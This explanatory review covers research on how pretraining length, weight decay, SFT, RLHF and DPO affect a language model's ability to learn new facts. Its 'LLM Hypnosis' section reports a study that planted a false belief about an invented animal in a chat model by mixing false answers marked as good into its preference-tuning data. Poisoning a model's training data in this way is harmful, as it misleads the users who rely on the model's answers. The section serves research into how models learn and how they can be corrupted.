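Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. Researchers usually define it as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, training becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds about $2/\eta$. Someone training a sharp model can take smaller steps and learn more slowly, or keep the usual steps and risk more damage. Moving the weights of a sharp model does more harm, though sharpness doesn't make them hard to move.

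### Longer pretraining, tested on tasks other than facts

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity directly in eight small transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and recorded how quickly its loss on unseen Vietnamese text fell.

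At first, training on the other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The 314M model's score improved by more than 1.5% from its value after the first cycle. But every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began right after the first cycle in the 5M and 12M models, and after the seventh in the 83M model. Mixing all eight languages, as in ordinary pretraining, delayed the decline in the 27M model but did not prevent it.

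The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling the size of the model delays the onset by about 77%. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with one billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the largest model tested. The onset is only the point at which learning stops improving, so a model just past it may still learn nearly as well as it ever did.

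No internal sign reliably tracked the decline. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53M model became inactive, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106M model. In the 12M model, which lost the most plasticity of the three models the researchers examined most closely, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. Average weight size grew in the 53M model while it was still improving, and shrank for a time in the 106M model after its decline had begun. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53M model and fell in the 106M model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that none of these signs explains the loss by itself.

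#### Overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked whether longer pretraining can make a base model a worse starting point for post-training. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on instruction data, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7B model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the onset formula, though the two studies measured different things.

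To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining. They also derived this result for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If the layers have width $d$ and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, learning the $n$th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, changes the noisy network's loss by at least

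$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Early features are strong, so the expression can be negative and the network can benefit from learning them despite the noise. Later features are weaker, and once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, the harm from added sensitivity to noise outweighs the benefit of learning each new feature.

In the 30M models, longer pretraining harmed old knowledge more often than it harmed new learning, and losing old knowledge is a different problem from having weights that are hard to change. In experiments that fine-tuned these models on six datasets, with the learning rate tuned for each new task, long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task for two datasets. For four, it worsened the prediction of ordinary web text, a measure of what the model had kept.

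Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the effect to the learning rate, which developers usually lower during pretraining. As the learning rate $\eta$ falls, the sharpness limit of $2/\eta$ rises, so training can move into sharper regions. The developers of SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B held the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Both models' estimated sharpness stayed flat until then and rose steeply afterwards. In SmolLM3, the forgetting caused by later fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

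The researchers note that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that lowering the rate is the cause. It is also unlikely to be the whole cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all of their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as more plastic, meaning that they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. A chat model that had changed in this way would learn a new fact easily but get worse at other things, as the Qwen3-14B chat model did in the false-fact experiment of Nutter and colleagues.

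#### Weight decay

Weight decay counters the growth of weights by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the optimizer that most developers use, a step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \gamma_t \lambda\, \theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.1.

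In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay ($\lambda$) and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks in reasoning, language understanding and safety. Values above 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. Of the values tried, 1.0 was best on the reasoning tasks for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 was best for a 1B model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 made the 1B base model slightly worse, increasing its loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but made the fine-tuned model noticeably better.

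Han and colleagues repeated the pretraining with only the weight decay changed, so their evidence about cause is stronger than a comparison of finished models. But they judged plasticity by the final score on each task, and a high score may also come from better features learned in pretraining. Consistent with this, information about topic and sentiment was easier to read from the internal states of models with higher weight decay.

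### Tests on facts

None of those four studies tested whether a model could learn a new fact. Kim and colleagues did, using checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B from different stages of pretraining. They trained each checkpoint on biomedical text and, ten times during the run, inserted passages about invented subjects from Chang and colleagues' dataset. Later checkpoints gained less on the invented facts and lost more on six general benchmarks. Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining ended with the best scores on both.

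The researchers also measured how evenly activity was spread over the feed-forward units, which they call knowledge entropy. For a layer in which unit $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the average activity, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It fell steadily during pretraining, and its correlation with how well the model learned the invented facts was 0.94. Any two quantities that decline over the same period will correlate, so this shows little about cause. In a more useful test, the researchers strengthened the least active half of the units in the final checkpoint. The model then learned more and forgot less, while weakening those units further had the opposite effect. The strengthened model still did worse than mid-stage checkpoints with similar knowledge entropy, so inactive units seem to explain only part of the decline in learning.

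These results appear to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that OLMo gained about as much from each exposure to an invented fact late in pretraining as early on. A difference in learning rate does not obviously explain the conflict, since Chang and colleagues found the same when they trained three checkpoints at one constant rate. However, they recorded the jump in probability soon after each exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of the run. A late checkpoint might learn each fact as well as an early one but retain less of it. Neither study tested this explanation.

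#### Six models and the news after their cutoffs

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn real facts. They gave six base models continued pretraining on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, mainly 6 billion tokens of high-quality educational text. They then tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on daily news from before and after the cutoff. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the training text, so a model usually had to learn about an event from another page. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

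| Model | Pretraining tokens | True/false, before cutoff | True/false, after cutoff | Multiple choice, before cutoff | Multiple choice, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | about 2 trillion | +7.7 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | about 4.2 trillion | +7.7 | +4.8 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4.2 trillion | +16.7 | +12.2 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | up to 9 trillion | −2.5 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
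| Llama 3.2 3B | up to 9 trillion | +3.0 | +4.9 | −2.6 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 15 trillion | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.1 |

Öncel and colleagues conclude that models with more pretraining relative to their size absorb less new knowledge. They acknowledge that Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since it had fewer tokens per parameter than most of the others and still gained little. They report a rank correlation of −0.63, which could easily arise by chance with only six models. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining data.

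In the table, OLMo 2 7B improved the most on true-or-false questions, but more on events from before its cutoff than on later ones, so much of its gain was not new knowledge. The researchers point out that many of the pages had appeared in earlier web crawls and could have refreshed older facts. Training may also have made the model better at answering true-or-false questions. Only the three Llama models, which had the most pretraining, did better on new events than on old ones in both formats. Llama 3.2 3B also gained more on new events than OLMo 2 1B did, despite having about twice as much pretraining. Models differ in how much they gain from the same kind of training, but the study gives only weak evidence that longer pretraining is the reason.

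It also shows that learning and forgetting tend to go together. Across 191 comparisons from runs with different models and settings, those with more newly correct answers tended to have more newly wrong ones. On the fitted line, each additional newly correct answer came with about 0.6 more newly wrong answers. Higher learning rates increased both, and at the highest rates the newly wrong answers equaled or outnumbered the newly correct ones. Intermediate rates gave the best balance, so a model trained at a rate too low for that model can appear to have lost plasticity.

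### How little post-training adds to the token count

All of this evidence concerns pretraining, which a chat model shares with its base model. Any plasticity lost in pretraining is lost in both models, so a loss of plasticity can explain a difference between them only if post-training causes more of it.

Post-training usually uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. OLMo 2's pretraining used about 4.2 trillion tokens. If its post-training made three passes over a million examples of 1,000 tokens each, it would use 3 billion tokens, or about 0.07% of the pretraining total. That is less than one of the 5-billion-token blocks in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, and their formula predicts that a 1B model starts to decline at 360 blocks. Large-scale reinforcement learning can involve much more text, but even a hundred times as much would add only about 7% to the pretraining total.

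If a model's ability to learn new facts declined only with the number of tokens it was trained on, a chat model should learn them almost as readily as its base model. Post-training would matter only if its method did more harm per token than pretraining does. It might, because it often repeats a small dataset, uses a narrow range of formats and rewards particular answers, and it usually starts from a model that has become sharper as its learning rate fell.

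### Too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, provide the most direct evidence that post-training can reduce plasticity. They fine-tuned a 4B base model, EvoLM-4B, on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The 32-epoch version scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning but lower afterwards. Its average over mathematics and general benchmarks rose from 10.0 to 14.9, while the 2-epoch version's rose from 9.1 to 17.0.

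The long fine-tuning moved the weights much further from the base model and changed a small subset of them by very large amounts. During reinforcement learning, the 32-epoch version had larger gradients than the other version, yet its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of lost plasticity. The optimizer may partly explain it. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a large gradient doesn't by itself produce a large step. It also keeps a running average of gradients, in which gradients that keep changing direction largely cancel out. If the reinforcement learning used a similar optimizer, large gradients in inconsistent directions would have moved the weights very little.

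The researchers tried two repairs before reinforcement learning. The first averages the weights of the overtrained model with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, averaging halves every change that fine-tuning made. The second repair starts from the averaged model, finds the units that contribute most to its overconfident predictions, and resets their weights to the base model's values. After reinforcement learning, averaging alone raised the score from 14.9 to 17.0, and the two repairs together raised it to 17.5. The combined result is slightly above the 2-epoch version's score, which suggests that the long fine-tuning had done no permanent harm.

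The repairs also removed some of what the model had learned from fine-tuning. The repaired model scored only 5.4 before reinforcement learning, so its 12.1-point gain partly reflects a lower starting point, and comparing final scores is fairer. The effect was smaller for Qwen3-8B trained to use tools in simulated customer service. After reinforcement learning, the moderately fine-tuned version averaged 53.8, the overtrained version 52.5 and the repaired version 53.9.

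This result may not apply to new facts, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues chose 32 epochs as an extreme case and used neither weight decay nor a falling learning rate. More importantly, a model that has become very sure of its answers produces few alternatives for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Continued pretraining doesn't have this limitation, because its documents contain the correct words even if the model wouldn't have produced them. A model could respond poorly to reinforcement learning and still learn from a news report that Ilse Marant designed the Tolvik Bridge.

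Other evidence also suggests that SFT changes a model's internal workings more than other stages do. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) finds that SFT quickly adds highly specialized features, while reinforcement learning makes more limited changes and largely preserves the base model's representations. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' view that heavy reinforcement learning had used up QwQ-32B's plasticity, although a much longer run might have different effects. Neither study compared how well a model learns new facts before and after each stage.

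### The order of training can matter more than the amount

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, measured how quickly a model can learn a changed fact. They wrote yearly records from 2000 to 2024 for at least 25,000 invented people, some of whom changed jobs or cities, and pretrained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on them. One group of models got each person's records in chronological order, and the other got them shuffled. They then used LoRA to teach each model new facts, such as a different employer, and counted the training steps until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the strongest competing answer.

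The models trained in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps. Zhao and Zhu found that a simple formula predicts the number of steps well, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed values:

$$\hat N = \frac{D_0}{\eta\, A\, \lVert g_0 \rVert_1}$$

Here $D_0$ is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the old and new answers, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lVert g_0 \rVert_1$ is the size of the initial gradient, and $A$ is a constant fitted once for all the models. Chronological training helped mainly by making the initial gradient larger. However, models trained entirely in chronological order did well on the latest facts but poorly on earlier ones. Shuffling the old records and keeping only the recent ones in order preserved the older knowledge and still made updates faster.

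Larger gradients accompanied faster learning in these experiments, but less movement and a smaller gain in those of Liu and colleagues. The larger initial gradients that Wu and colleagues measured in the Qwen3 8B chat model are therefore not evidence of lost plasticity. A large gradient may mean that training can correct a wrong answer quickly, or that successive steps are pulling in different directions.

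Zhao and Zhu also tested a chat model, Gemma-2-9B-it. They gave one copy a short stage of continued pretraining with older records shuffled and recent ones in chronological order. A second copy was trained on the same records, all shuffled. The original chat model needed 1.3 times as many steps to learn a changed fact as the first copy, and the second copy needed 1.8 times as many as the first. The same amount of further training on the same records therefore made the model quicker or slower to update than before, depending on their order, which is difficult to explain if training simply reduces a network's capacity to learn.

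The experiment measured how quickly one answer changed, and the count stopped once the new answer became more probable than the old one. It doesn't show whether the model would recall the fact in other wordings. Zhao and Zhu also did not test the base version of Gemma, so their experiment doesn't show whether post-training had made the chat model slower to change its answer.

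## What preference tuning does to the probability of a new fact

Preference tuning could slow the learning of a new fact without causing loss of plasticity, that is, without making a model's weights any harder to change. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so when training makes some answers more likely, others become less likely. If the new fact is that Ilse Marant designed the Tolvik Bridge, and preference tuning has made her name a less likely answer, later training has to raise its probability further in the chat model than in the base model.

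### The RLHF objective

RLHF trains a model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

$x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that answer. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives the answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the trained model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers, and it grows as that model moves away from the reference. $\beta$ sets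 the weight of this divergence as a penalty against the reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the model that maximizes this objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and equals the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers. An answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model if its $\exp(r/\beta)$ is above $Z(x)$, and less likely if it is below. This applies even to answers that no person ever compared with another, because the reward model can score any answer. A correct but unremarkable answer can therefore lose probability just because the reward model scores other answers higher.

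The size of the loss depends on $\beta$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compare two answers that the reference model finds equally likely but whose rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the higher-reward answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, it ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. When two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a correct answer that began one-fifteenth as likely as another with the same reward remains one-fifteenth as likely.

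These results describe what perfect optimization would produce, and real training may stop well short of that. The KL penalty also works against the concentration. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone collapses a model's range of outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the reward term, with the penalty only opposing it.

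The KL penalty applies only during preference tuning. The next-token loss that developers use for continued pretraining or synthetic documents has no term that keeps the chat model close to its reference model, so the penalty cannot explain why a finished chat model would resist a new fact. Developers who want such a term in later training have to add one, as Chen and colleagues did in their circuit experiments.

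### The DPO loss

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. DPO assumes that people's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ compares an answer's current probability with its probability under the reference model. In terms of this ratio, the loss is

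$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over a set of such comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each step raises the log probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

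The loss includes only the preferred and rejected answers, and their log probabilities affect it only through the difference between them. The loss falls by the same amount whether the preferred answer gains 2 units of log probability while the rejected one stays the same, or the preferred answer loses 10 while the rejected one loses 12.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out where probability goes when training makes a rejected token less likely. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A training step that makes a rejected token less likely lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of these other tokens gains most. The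 table shows one such step, with a step size of 1, for an invented example with four possible one-token answers.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, the most likely | 80% | 89.0% |
| B, never compared | 15% | 8.7% |
| C, never compared | 4% | 2.1% |
| D, rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

Answer D had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the nine points A gained came from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as it often is when a person or another model wrote the answers. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which the table leaves out, but in their experiments every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the preferred ones.

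In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how DPO on a public set of human comparisons changed the log probabilities of answers in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Preferred answers fell by 11.9 and rejected answers by 26.4. Unrelated answers fell slightly more, by 27.6, while the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. These figures are totals over answers of many tokens, so the change per token is much smaller.

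Changing the loss can prevent most of this. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push against rejected answers that were already improbable, preferred answers rose by 1.2 and unrelated ones fell by only 1.4. The gap between preferred and rejected answers still widened by 8.5, compared with 14.5 under ordinary DPO. How heavily preference tuning suppresses other answers therefore depends on the loss and settings, and may differ greatly between two chat models.

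### Which stage narrows a model's answers

Chat models clearly spread their probability less widely than base models do, as the hypothesis predicts. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, computed a branching factor, $B = \exp(\bar H)$, where $\bar H$ is the average entropy per token of a model's output. A value of 12 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 12 tokens. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the base models' branching factors were usually two to five times those of the chat models. At the start of an answer, the difference was sometimes tenfold, with 12 for a base model and 1.2 for the chat model.

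Much of this narrowing may be in style. When Yang, Li and Holtzman gave a base model the first few words of a chat-style answer, its branching factor dropped quickly too. They suggest that post-training steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already write. A chat model's style could therefore be far more predictable than its base model's, while both models give "Marant" the same probability after "designed by Ilse".

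Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the narrowing through the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and used numerical representations of whole texts to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared three lines of models from one base model. The Think line learned to reason at length from 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line learned from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

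| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

In the two model lines that had both SFT and preference tuning, SFT accounts for more of the loss. The split is less clear for Instruct than it looks in the table. Its SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT, so its figure of −38 combines the earlier collapse with a partial recovery on the broader data. Karouzos and colleagues point out that after SFT the Think model had little diversity left for DPO to remove, so its small loss at that stage does not show that DPO is harmless. The study did not include DPO applied directly to the base model.

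*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics (2026)* also attributes more of the narrowing to SFT than to preference tuning. It finds that SFT selects part of the base model's range of outputs and that later preference tuning stays within that part. If this narrowing does make new facts harder to learn, a chat model trained with SFT but without preference tuning would still have most of the problem.

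The theory of GX-Chen and colleagues does not fully explain the RL-Zero result. The RL-Zero models were trained without a KL penalty, which under the theory should have made them the most prone to collapse, yet they kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. They were also much less accurate on school mathematics, scoring 50% to 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Some loss of diversity comes from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect on six tasks with checkable answers. When they compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop remained on the mathematics tasks and 38% on one coding benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Think line lost 79% of its diversity, and taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate. A model can therefore settle firmly on a false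 answer, and someone correcting an outdated fact would face this problem. But the diversity measure compares the meanings of whole answers, so it does not give the probability of any particular name.

### How much further a new answer has to climb

Suppose that after the words "The Tolvik Bridge is the work of Ilse", a base model gives "Marant" a probability of 1% and the chat model gives it 0.01%. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. The distance to a probability of 50% is easiest to see in log-odds, which for a probability $p$ are

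$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the base model starts by giving the new fact a probability of 1%, its log-odds are about −4.6. If the chat model starts at 0.01%, its log-odds are about −9.2. To reach 50%, where the log-odds are 0, the chat model's log-odds must rise twice as much as the base model's, although its starting probability is a hundred times lower. Each further tenfold drop in the starting probability would add only about 2.3 to the required rise.

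The next-token loss pushes the correct token's logit up by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This value is almost the same for the two models, at 0.99 for the base model and 0.9999 for the chat model. If each training step raised the logit by a tenth of this value and changed nothing else, the base model would reach 50% in about 56 steps and the chat model in about 102. The chat model would need more steps because its sharper distribution starts the correct token further from 50%. Zhao and Zhu fitted a similar formula to the speed of updates, in which the number of steps is proportional to the initial gap between the old and new answers.

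Training also lowers the logits of competing tokens, each in proportion to its probability, which partly offsets the longer path. If one wrong surname has nearly all the remaining probability, its logit falls about as fast as the logit of "Marant" rises, so the gap closes twice as fast. In the example, the chat model would then need about 51 steps, while the base model would still need about 56 if its remaining probability were spread thinly over thousands of surnames. The example shows that a confident model need not be slow to correct, but it cannot predict how many steps a real model would take, because real logits all depend on the same weights and do not move independently.

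The hypothesis also assumes that post-training makes the new answer much less likely in the text used for continued pretraining. Neither model was trained on text about the bridge, so both may give "Marant" a tiny probability at first. The evidence for narrowing also comes mostly from answers to prompts, while continued pretraining uses news reports and encyclopedia pages. A chat model could be very predictable in conversation but much closer to its base model when predicting the next word of a news report.

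Even a real difference in starting probability would mostly affect how long training takes. In Nutter and colleagues' false-fact experiment, the chat model caught up with the grafted model well before training ended, so the final result would hardly have changed if the probability had taken somewhat longer to rise.

### Where a chat model keeps its facts

Post-training might also rearrange a model's stored knowledge, so that new facts no longer fit where pretraining would have put them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such a change in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in the subject, such as the claims that Paris is in France and that Seattle is in France, and asked whether each was true. They then copied the model's internal state from the true statement into its processing of the false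 one, one layer and one token at a time. A position carried the relevant knowledge if copying the state there moved the model's answer towards "true".

The resulting maps were almost identical before and after post-training. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the maps for Llama's base and chat versions was between 0.98 and 0.998. Copying internal states from the base model into the chat model almost always worked, but copying them in the other direction often failed. This suggests that the chat model kept the base model's way of representing facts and added new ones.

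This makes a wholesale rearrangement of factual memory unlikely. The evidence about learning is weaker, because Du and colleagues tested simple facts that the models already knew, such as the countries of cities and the Spanish words for English ones. The maps are also coarse, since they show layers and token positions averaged over many statements. Two models could store facts in the same places and still differ in how easily they learn a new one, or in how much probability they give it before training.

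### Preference tuning that installs false facts

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference tuning could teach Zephyr 7B, a chat model, that an invented animal exists, which it could not do if it only changed style. They wrote false answers, including descriptions of an animal called a "wag", and marked them as good. These answers made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest were ordinary feedback. They trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate ratings of good and bad answers instead of pairs.

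After training on about 200 examples, the finished chat model chose the false claim in 97% of two-option multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The experiment included no base model, so it cannot show whether one would have learned faster. The training examples also contained the false answers in full, and raising the probability of a supplied answer is close to what SFT does. This may explain more of the result than the comparison with bad answers does. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that preference tuning leaves a model's factual answers fixed, or that a chat model cannot learn a new claim from a modest amount of training.

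### Reinforcement learning and factual recall

A low starting probability matters far more in reinforcement learning than in training on documents, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model writes. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% has a 72% chance of producing it at least once in 128 attempts. At 0.01%, the chance is 1.3%. In the document example, the same hundredfold difference less than doubled the number of steps, but here it almost removes the opportunity to learn.

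Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to improve the factual recall of chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered questions without writing out their reasoning and were rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to its starting level, even though the researchers had removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama improved from 30.2% to 46.4%, while SFT and DPO on the same task left Llama at 29.5% and 30.5%.

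The gains came mostly from answers that the models already gave occasionally. Among Natural Questions items that a model first got wrong, reinforcement learning fixed about 52% of those whose right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, but only 6% to 13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. Given 256 attempts per question, the original models found nearly as many right answers as the trained ones. Yang, Zang and colleagues conclude that the training moved probability towards knowledge the models already had.

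Training only on questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples produced 83% of the full gain, though these questions made up only about 18% of the training data. Some of the right answers did appear over many repeated attempts, and the reward then made them more common. But reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which the models began with 4% to 5% accuracy. A question about a bridge that opened after the knowledge cutoff would be even harder.

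In these results, reinforcement learning, itself a form of post-training, made suppressed answers easier to recall in chat models. This is evidence against the idea that post-training permanently suppresses unlikely answers. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on which answers are rewarded, and rewarding correct facts can partly reverse the suppression that rewarding pleasing answers may have caused.

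Rewarding correct answers can also make false statements more probable. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six Qwen and OLMo models on factual questions, letting them reason before they answered. The reward depended only on the final answer, so if a model wrote in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona but still answered correctly, training made the whole text more probable, including the mistake.

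The researchers collected false statements from the models' reasoning, turned them into multiple-choice questions, and tested the models at checkpoints throughout training. The models chose a false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after training had rewarded it. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.17 points. The models learned statements they had later withdrawn in their reasoning just as well as those they had not withdrawn. They generally still recalled the false statements through a second epoch of training.

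One half of the study applied reinforcement learning to finished post-trained models, using trivia questions. Recall of rewarded false statements rose by 4.01 points, while recall of the comparison statements fell by 0.13, although Atmakuru and Goyal had expected the models' already sharpened distributions to leave less room for change. The other half started with base models, which went through continued pretraining on a set of stories, then SFT and reinforcement learning. In that half, recall of rewarded false statements rose by 5.66 points. The two halves also used different questions, so the larger rise does not show that base models learn such statements more readily.

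The models had written these false statements themselves, so each one already had some probability before the reward raised it. Choosing a statement from a list is also easier than stating it unprompted, though the models did become more likely to write the false statements.

Atmakuru and Goyal repeated the story experiment with a KL penalty, which reduced memorization by only 0.52 points on average. The penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. A stronger one might have prevented more of the false learning, along with some useful learning.

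## Why a chat model may store a new fact and not answer with it

After training on reports about the Tolvik Bridge, a chat model may store the designer's name, Ilse Marant, and still not give it when a user asks who designed the bridge. To the user, this looks the same as not having learned the name. The model may have tied the name to the wording of the reports, or stored it in a form it can't use in reasoning. It may also decline to answer because the bridge opened after its knowledge cutoff, or give an answer it learned earlier. Several of these failures also affect base models, so a wrong answer from a chat model is weak evidence that post-training made the fact harder to learn.

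### Documents in training, questions in use

Developers usually get new facts as documents, but users ask about them in questions. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested how much the form of the training text matters for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 epochs on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, all after its cutoff, and it then answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly. By contrast, fine-tuning on example conversations taught it ten tones of voice so well that another model matched its replies to the right tone 96% of the time.

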